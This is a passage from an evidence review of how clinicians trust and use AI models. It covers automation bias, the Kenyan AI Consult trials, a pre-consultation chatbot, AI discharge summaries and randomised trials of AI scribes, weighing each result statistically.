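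Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as a model without seeing its suggestions. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often by running their assistant in every consultation but displaying it in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the assistant on screen and 38.8% with it hidden. Reliance on the assistant may therefore explain about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and the rest would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.09).

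Doctors using the assistant also had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it, though the comparison group was not allowed any reference works. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

The errors that language models make on their own are also hard to spot. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in a September 2026 study found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Experienced doctors may do better, but they usually work in a hurry as well.

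The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggest that doctors may keep misplaced trust in an AI even after seeing what happens to their patients. The AI had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, even though the recoveries they saw didn't depend on the classification. When the treatment didn't work for anyone, most physicians still failed to override the AI. Feedback in real care is much less clear, so doctors may find it even harder to learn from.

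### Advice from a machine or a specialist

Physicians don't seem to trust advice much more or less because an AI wrote it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human.

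Other experiments have found preferences, but in opposite directions. According to *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*, doctors in a study by Shekar and colleagues rated AI answers as less accurate than human ones when they knew the source, and about equally accurate when they didn't. But in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labelled as an AI's higher than advice labelled as a radiologist's. The tasks differed, and a doctor may reasonably expect a computer to be better at one job than another.

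The October result fits the rapid spread of these tools and suggests that many academic internists no longer have a strong prejudice against AI advice, but it doesn't show that their trust is well placed. Physicians who treated the AI's advice and the specialist's alike trusted the AI too little if its advice was better, and too much if it was worse. An experiment on labels can test whether trust is well placed only if it includes advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

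### What marketing and enthusiasm might do

Doctors have become more hopeful about AI, but many are still worried. In the AMA's survey from early 2026, 76% of physicians said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. Forty percent were equally excited and concerned. When asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% said proof of safety and effectiveness was important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy.

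Clinicians' trust in AI probably matters in practice. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, but that they often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If so, anything that raises trust in general will lead clinicians to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

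Marketing plausibly raises clinicians' trust in language models, but no study seems to have isolated its effect. Companies advertise low error rates, exam scores and partnerships with journals, presumably because they expect these to reassure doctors.

Of the things that may make people trust a model, citations have the best evidence of an effect. Besides their own results, Chanda and colleagues mention experiments in which people without medical expertise trusted a model's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. Doctors are presumably harder to fool with a random citation, but the CORA results suggest that a relevant one can mislead them.

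A journal's name may also increase clinicians' trust. An opinion piece on Doximity's website warns of a "journal halo effect", in which doctors trust a product because of the journals it works with. Doximity has an interest in making this warning, because its rival OpenEvidence advertises such partnerships. The CORA experiment can't show whether the effect exists, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks.

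Visible reasoning also affects how willing physicians say they are to act on a model's output. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank the outputs of several models by how much they would rely on them. They ranked the output of OpenAI's o3 first in 57.7% of cases when they preferred its reasoning, but in only one of 50 cases when they rejected it. These rankings measure physicians' stated intentions rather than their actions with patients. Fluent wording might have a similar effect even when the reasoning is poor, but testing that would require showing physicians the same advice written well and badly.

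Colleagues can discourage clinicians from relying on a model as well as encourage them to. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who used no generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool. A doctor who reads this might well keep quiet about using a model. The experiment didn't test whether doctors trust a model more once their colleagues have adopted it.

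Praise from people in authority could also raise trust, and professional bodies seem to take that possibility seriously. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. Neither the praise nor the objection is evidence of what doctors do.

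A cheap experiment could test how marketing affects doctors' trust in a model. Researchers would show half the doctors a product page with an accuracy figure, endorsements and journal logos, and the other half a plain description. All the doctors would then get the same advice from the model, some of it wrong. If those who saw the product page followed more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, the marketing would have made their trust less well placed.

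### Good advice that doctors reject

Physicians can lose more right answers by distrusting a model than by relying on it wrongly. In the CORA experiment, there were 61 cases in which physicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice from CORA, and 17 in which they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Which risk is bigger depends on how accurate the model is. CORA was right most of the time, so ignoring it was usually the bigger risk. In Qazi's trial, one group received flawed advice in half of the cases, and more suspicion would have helped. In NOHARM, doctors who left GPT-5.4's important recommendations out of their plans also lost more by doing so than the debate about automation bias would lead one to expect.

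The same pattern appears with image software. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw a program's diagnosis. When the two diagnoses differed, clinicians accepted the program's advice in 79.2% of cases, and were right in 95.9% of those. When they rejected it, they were right in only 31.7% of cases.

Professors rejected the program's advice more often than junior residents did, and they were right in 42% of their rejections, compared with about 17% for the junior residents. This partly supports the scoping review's suggestion that experienced clinicians, who have less to gain from AI, are sensibly more sceptical of it, although most of the professors' rejections were still wrong.

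Physicians can also trust the same model too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from a reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones. They made significantly fewer such mistakes overall with an agentic model, which uses tools such as search and shows its steps. Telling doctors to be more careful would probably make them reject more correct outputs as well as incorrect ones, so they need help distinguishing the two.

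### Remedies that researchers have tried

In the AMA survey, 92% of physicians want more education about AI. But Qazi's trial shows only that 20 hours of training is not enough. A proper test of whether training helps would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

**Showing sources** helps doctors accept good advice, but the CORA results suggest that it can also make them less likely to reject bad advice. Ashoo divides checking an answer into three steps: whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the model has interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A link makes only the first step quick. A doctor who did all three for every answer would save little time, so most will probably stop after the first.

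Explanations have had mixed success in helping clinicians judge when to trust a model. In Jabbour's experiment, biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to correct this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones didn't significantly raise it. In some studies in the scoping review, however, explanations raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones.

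The evidence for **deciding first** as a safeguard is disappointing, even though a doctor who has written down a diagnosis can see when the model disagrees. In an experiment Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. The physicians in the CORA study always answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

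In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having the doctor give it. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. The order did seem to affect the AI's answers. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that was given the doctor's three diagnoses repeated all of them 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, all three diagnoses matched only 3% of the time. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore probably leave her own diagnosis out of the prompt, because she may mistake repetition for independent agreement and become more confident without good reason.

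**Stated uncertainty** is the least tested of these remedies. A model that flagged weak evidence could help doctors decide which answers to check, if its warnings matched its errors. Developers can make models more cautious, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a method that raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%. But that was a test of models, and there seems to be no trial yet of whether such questions or warnings help doctors reject a language model's bad advice.

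### Loss of skill

A doctor who loses skill becomes worse at recognising bad advice, so trust that is well placed today may not stay that way. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and the concern was more pronounced among those in their first ten years of practice. The *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI also assumes such a loss.

The best-known evidence comes from image software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the program, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. The result also may not carry over to language models, because watching a screen for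 growths is quite unlike working out a diagnosis from a patient's history.

The closest evidence for language models comes from students who were still learning the skill. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues, who randomised 496 fourth-year medical students in China and analysed 389 of them. Some could ask an AI for answers, some had an AI that only prompted them to explain their reasoning, and some had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, every student got one difficult case.

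| Help during practice | Right diagnosis a week later, without AI |
|---|---|
| AI that prompted reasoning but gave no answers | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Students who could get answers learned less than those who had to reason, but they did no worse than those who practised alone. So the way a model helps may matter more than whether students use one. But this is only one case, and more than a fifth of the students were missing from the analysis.

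No study seems to have measured whether qualified doctors diagnose worse on their own after months of using a language model. Some may even improve, and eight of the Kenyan clinicians interviewed for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* said they learned from their clinic's AI tool. Testing this would require little more than a set of new cases every year, with the model switched off, and a comparison group of doctors who had not been using one, though such doctors are getting harder to find.

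## Do patients do better when clinicians use a model?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). About 2% of patients had a treatment failure whether or not their clinician had a model. Clinicians with the model kept better records, but it is unclear from the trial whether patients benefited, because the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

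### How the trial worked

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, relies on clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior colleague to ask. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic medical record. Each time an officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore, and a red alert warns of something serious. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but could leave their decision unchanged. In one case, an alert helped an officer notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

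The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and counted each patient in the group of the officer who treated them. This is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups of patients. If the researchers had assigned patients individually, an officer could have learned something from an alert and applied it to the next patient, who was supposed to get care without the model.

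The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them. Most were adults under 56, and 60% had a fever or an infection. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. None of the patients, callers or physicians knew which officers had the model.

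The trial excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral. A warning might matter most for these patients, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI Consult could help them.

### Why 2.2% can be a better result than 2.0%

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Those figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the model. But the adjusted odds ratio, which was the trial's main result, was 0.77, meaning 23% lower odds of failure with the model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. (The upper limit matches the raw ratio only by coincidence.)

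The two results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The researchers seem not to have balanced the groups within each clinic, so chance gave some clinics mostly officers with the model and others mostly officers without it. These six clinics had some of the largest imbalances:

| Clinic | Patients with the model | Patients without it |
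|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Mathare North | 303 | 92 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Langata | 64 | 221 |

This can reverse a result, as in a hypothetical case where clinic A treats sicker patients than clinic B and most of clinic A's officers happen to have the model.

| | Failures with the model | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
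| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The model cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but seems to increase them when the clinics' results are combined. This effect, called Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the patients whose clinicians used the model attended the clinic where failure was common anyway.

Agweyu and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting each clinic have its own underlying failure rate in the analysis, so they mostly compared patients within the same clinic. They also allowed for differences between officers, which keeps one busy officer with many failures from swaying the result too much. When they also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

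The adjusted ratio is a fairer estimate than the raw one, but a few more failures in one group would have changed it noticeably, because the whole trial had only 196, or fewer than two per officer. Kawangware had only 24 patients without the model, so at a 2% failure rate we would expect none or one of them to have a failure. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model, but these results are not independent, because the method used pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

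### What the interval leaves open

Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. If the trial's result applied to all of them, the interval would allow for anything between the first and last rows of this table:

| | Odds ratio | Treatment failures per 1,000 patients | Treatment failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 0.55 | 13 fewer | 5,200 fewer |
| Best estimate | 0.77 | 5 fewer | 2,000 fewer |
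| Least favourable | 1.08 | 1 more | 400 more |

(The odds ratios and the figures per 1,000 come from slightly different statistical methods.)

The abstract concludes that the model "did not reduce treatment failure" and that any benefit is probably modest. The first claim is too strong, because the data fit a real reduction better than no effect. The second depends on what counts as modest, since 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients is a small number, but only about 20 per 1,000 had a failure without the model.

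The trial was too small to establish whether the model reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues chose its size to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that officers could ignore. The failure rate without the model was almost exactly the 2% they had planned for, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. On similar assumptions, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients to reliably detect a reduction as small as their best estimate.

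Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His co-author Alastair Denniston said there that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

The evidence on safety is also weaker than the word "safe" in the abstract suggests. In the group with the model, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the group without it, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. The odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval of 0.30 to 1.94 includes both a large benefit and nearly doubled odds of death or admission. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that finding no difference does not show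 equal safety. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

However, AI Consult does not need a large effect to be worth its price. At $0.04 per patient, preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would cost $8 per failure, and preventing only one would cost $40. Spending on antibiotics was also about $0.15 per patient lower with the model (interval $0.04 to $0.25), which would more than cover the fee. The researchers had not planned the antibiotic analysis in advance, and neither calculation includes the cost of building and maintaining the software or training people to use it.

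### Better records, but much the same treatment

The family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the model, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

These ratings describe what officers wrote down. The software let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from text the model wrote. A copied plan can still help a patient if the officer carries it out, but reviewers who see only the record can't check whether the officer did.

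The researchers also looked at particular conditions, and there the model made little difference:

| Measure | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients who got an antibiotic | 76% | 79% |
| Feverish patients whose treatment was right, including no antibiotic | 42% | 46% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions with a negative test or no test | 20% | 24% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
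| Young children assessed who got a diagnosis of malnutrition | 38% | 36% |
| Adults flagged as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 50% | 54% |

The antibiotic figures come from only 315 patients and the antimalarial figures from 59, so the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. Still, more than half of the feverish patients in each group got the wrong treatment, so a tool meant to catch such errors had a lot of room to help. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for an alert to change.

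The only statistically significant difference was in diabetes risk, where officers unexpectedly flagged fewer people when they had the model. The researchers suggest that the model recognised people who already had diabetes, so they were no longer counted as at risk. That is possible, but the difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference would have mattered little to most patients, because only about one in 20 of the people flagged in either group got a diabetes test.

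### Red alerts that officers did not follow

The effect on patients may have been weak because officers often didn't follow the model's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

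In most of the 716 decisions that the physicians judged unjustified, officers had failed to follow good advice fully. They followed only 195 alerts fully, so at least 521 of these decisions involved advice that they followed partly or not at all. Only 82 of the 1,000 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so the advice was good in at least 439 of these cases. The other decisions could include some in which officers followed bad advice. Doctors in the NOHARM study ignored good advice in much the same way.

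The officers may have had better reasons than those recorded. A drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may have refused a test. In the 2025 survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. About one red alert in 24 contained advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so following every alert would have harmed some patients.

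Patients might plausibly have done better if officers had followed more of the advice, but the trial can't show this because the officers chose which advice to follow. The cases in which they followed it probably differed from the others in ways that also affect recovery.

### Why the 2025 study gave a better impression

A year before the trial's results appeared, Korom and colleagues published a study of an almost identical tool in 15 of the same clinics. They reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, and estimated that it could prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's visits a year. The news site iAfrica described the study as evidence that AI can "improve health outcomes".

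| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 106 officers, balanced within each clinic | 103 officers, unevenly spread across clinics |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, peer champions and personal scores | No added incentives |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
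| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Both studies assigned the tool to officers at random, and the earlier one had the advantage of balancing the groups within clinics. The studies differ mainly in what the researchers measured. In the 2025 study, physicians who did not know which visits had used AI Consult read a sample of records and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. These ratings measure the process of care, and the later trial also found improvements in such measures.

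Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they felt eight days after the visit. Only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the 2025 study didn't show better health outcomes either, and iAfrica's report claimed more than the evidence supported.

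Fewer treatment errors need not lead to many more recoveries, because most errors don't cause a treatment failure within two weeks. The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it, but only about 2% of patients have a treatment failure. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, usually does the patient no visible harm, though it costs money and contributes to resistance. Preventing 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits could therefore prevent only five treatment failures.

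The error ratings were also inconsistent. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one. A more serious concern is that notes written with AI Consult were longer, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so physicians may have marked down some officers working without it for questions they had asked but not recorded. OpenAI also selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, although the physicians didn't know which visits had used its model.

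Encouragement may have mattered too. In the first month, officers with the tool got training but no coaching, and made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than officers without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached them and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. After that, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than officers without the tool, and the share of their visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. For the other officers, the software recorded alerts without showing them, and the share stayed at about 40%. Some of the improvement may have come from Penda making the software faster during the first month.

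The trial's timing could also have made its result look weaker. It started in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended. Many officers in its comparison group had probably been using AI Consult until that week, and Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid the mistakes that set off red alerts. If those habits lasted, the trial compared officers who had the model with officers who had recently learned from it.

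Patient outcomes can also make good care look bad. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they wanted. If so, an officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic may see more patients return or go elsewhere.

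The 2025 study also includes two deaths that Korom and colleagues think correct use of AI Consult might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer had no access to it and couldn't see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool but may never have seen its alerts, because the display was unreliable at the time. The alerts in both cases were about the right problem, and the cases show how a model could save a life. They are weak evidence that it does, because AI Consult produced a red alert at some point in almost half of all visits and so would often have produced one before a death even if its alerts were useless.

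### A chatbot before the specialist's appointment

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a different use of a model. A chatbot called PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model, questions patients before they see a specialist. The specialist then reads its report, which contains the patient's history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial took place at two hospitals in western China, and many Chinese patients go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor first.

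The researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed 2,069 of them. Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes when patients had used it alone, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could use PreA by themselves.

Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the ordinary ones, so their net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time with the chatbot and the doctor rose from 4.4 to 6.7 minutes. This may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital where patients are waiting anyway. Specialists who took part also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who didn't, but the specialists were not randomly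 assigned to take part.

Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the ordinary report. But the ordinary report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 compared with 3.44), but they knew they had used it. Sanjay Basu, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes both points in a 2026 commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, and adds that a shorter visit is not obviously better when visits already last only four minutes. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, whether patients had to come back or whether anyone was harmed.

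Tao and colleagues checked whether PreA changed what specialists wrote. They trained a program to distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. If so, it is also a reason to doubt that PreA improved the specialists' decisions, since better diagnoses and treatment should have made the notes differ. The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot can save specialists time, but almost none about its effect on patients' health.

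### Discharge summaries in London

A study of AI discharge summaries in London, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, used the records of patients admitted in 2022 and 2023 (Yesil, 2026). Those patients had gone home long before the model summarised their stays, so its summaries couldn't have helped or harmed them. Yesil's headline, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, calls the study a trial, but it didn't test the model in live care.

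A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. According to Imperial College London, its researchers had GPT-4o mini write the summaries for about half of 1,294 hospital stays and used the clinicians' original summaries for the rest. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed them without knowing which ones the model had written. They were willing to approve 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

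The model's summaries also seemed less dangerous. About 26.2% of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the follow-up plan, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. But 26.2% is still a lot for a document that other doctors will act on. The doctors rejected or wanted major changes to only 8% of the model's summaries, so at least 18% must have scored 3 or higher and still been approved. Many of these problems may have been quick to fix, but a busy doctor could also miss them.

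A similar Dutch comparison was less favourable to the model. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete. The two studies used different tools and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the doctors' summaries seem to have been much better in the Dutch hospital than in London. A model is more useful where the existing summaries are poor.

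Neither comparison shows what happens when a doctor edits the model's draft at the end of a shift, which is how Imperial intends hospitals to use it. A pilot at Stanford comes closer. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 hospital doctors used a model for ten weeks to summarise patients' stays, with low potential for harm, modest time savings and less burnout. The pilot was far too small to show whether patients were safer after leaving hospital. A trial could test that by randomly assigning wards to use the drafts and counting missed follow-up tests, medication errors and readmissions.

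### How many trials there are

Randomised trials of language models in patient care are still rare. The *Nature Medicine* review that covered studies up to September 2025 found only 19, though the number has grown since. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, reported a trial of a chatbot meant for patients at home, so it is less relevant to what clinicians gain from a model. Randomised trials of AI scribes are mostly about clinicians' time and workload.

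KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) reports that researchers found 14 randomised trials of language models in digestive disease worldwide. Four had published results and ten were still running. Most were exploratory and took place at a single centre, and only some used data from real patients.

Older reviews of medical AI can make the evidence for language models look stronger than it is. In a 2024 review of randomised trials of clinical AI, cited by Basu, 69% of the trials tested software that reads images, and 63% took place at a single site. A program that highlights growths during a colonoscopy has one task, and researchers can count the growths it helps doctors find. AI Consult comments on conditions ranging from malaria to high blood pressure, and Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which outcome a trial of such a tool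 should measure.

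## Do AI scribes save time, relieve burnout and cut costs?

AI scribes save clinicians a little time, probably less than half an hour a day on average, and seem to leave them less exhausted, but they may well raise the cost of care. Scribing is an easier task than the one a tool such as AI Consult performs, since it only involves recording what people said and doesn't require working out what is wrong with the patient.

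### From speech to a signed note

Products differ, but most scribes work roughly like this:

1. The clinician tells the patient about the recording and asks for consent. Most patients agree.
2. A phone or microphone records the conversation, and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript.
3. A language model rewrites the transcript as a clinical note. Nabla, one of the products below, has used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 for this, according to a trial registration on Syfrah.
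4. The draft appears in the patient's electronic record.
5. The clinician corrects the draft, adds anything nobody said aloud (such as what she felt when she pressed on the abdomen) and signs it.
6. Billing staff or another program choose billing codes from the signed note. Some scribes suggest codes themselves.

An AI scribe saves the clinician typing, but asking for consent and checking the draft take some time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which clinicians rated 494 drafts. They reported that less than a quarter of the text needed changing in 84% of the drafts, but only 21% needed no changes. Frequent users' notes also became 7% longer, so the next doctor who opens the record has more to read.

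### Two trials with random assignment

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or write notes as usual for two months. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that time per note fell 9.5% with Nabla relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell 1.7% with DAX, but the interval runs from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so DAX may have saved nearly as much time as Nabla or none.

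These savings are small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But doctors in the comparison group also became 18 seconds faster, so only 23 seconds of the saving can be credited to Nabla. The equivalent figure for DAX was 5 seconds, according to eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. Microsoft advertised a saving of five minutes per visit for DAX's successor.

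Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, but the average time savings include visits without a scribe. If all the savings came from visits with a scribe, Nabla saved about 78 seconds each time it was used and DAX about 15. Doctors may have chosen the visits where a scribe helped most, so using one at every visit might not save as much per visit.

Burnout scores improved about equally with both products, although DAX users saved almost no time. On the Mini-Z, a survey scored from 10 to 50 where higher is better, doctors gained 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla relative to the comparison group.

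The second trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), randomly assigned 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, to get a scribe made by Abridge in week 1, week 7 or week 13. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The trial lasted 24 weeks, but everyone had access to a scribe from week 13, so only the first half compared clinicians with a scribe to colleagues without one.

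Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), or about 20% according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main measure, rose by 0.14 points, which was not significant under the trial's rules.

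Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (interval 10 to 33 minutes). Work outside normal hours fell by 30 minutes a day, but this result depended on a few extreme days. Without the top 3% of daily observations, the reduction was 11 minutes and no longer significant. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, says the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, but that figure seems to be the less reliable reduction in after-hours work.

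### Five institutions and 8,581 clinicians

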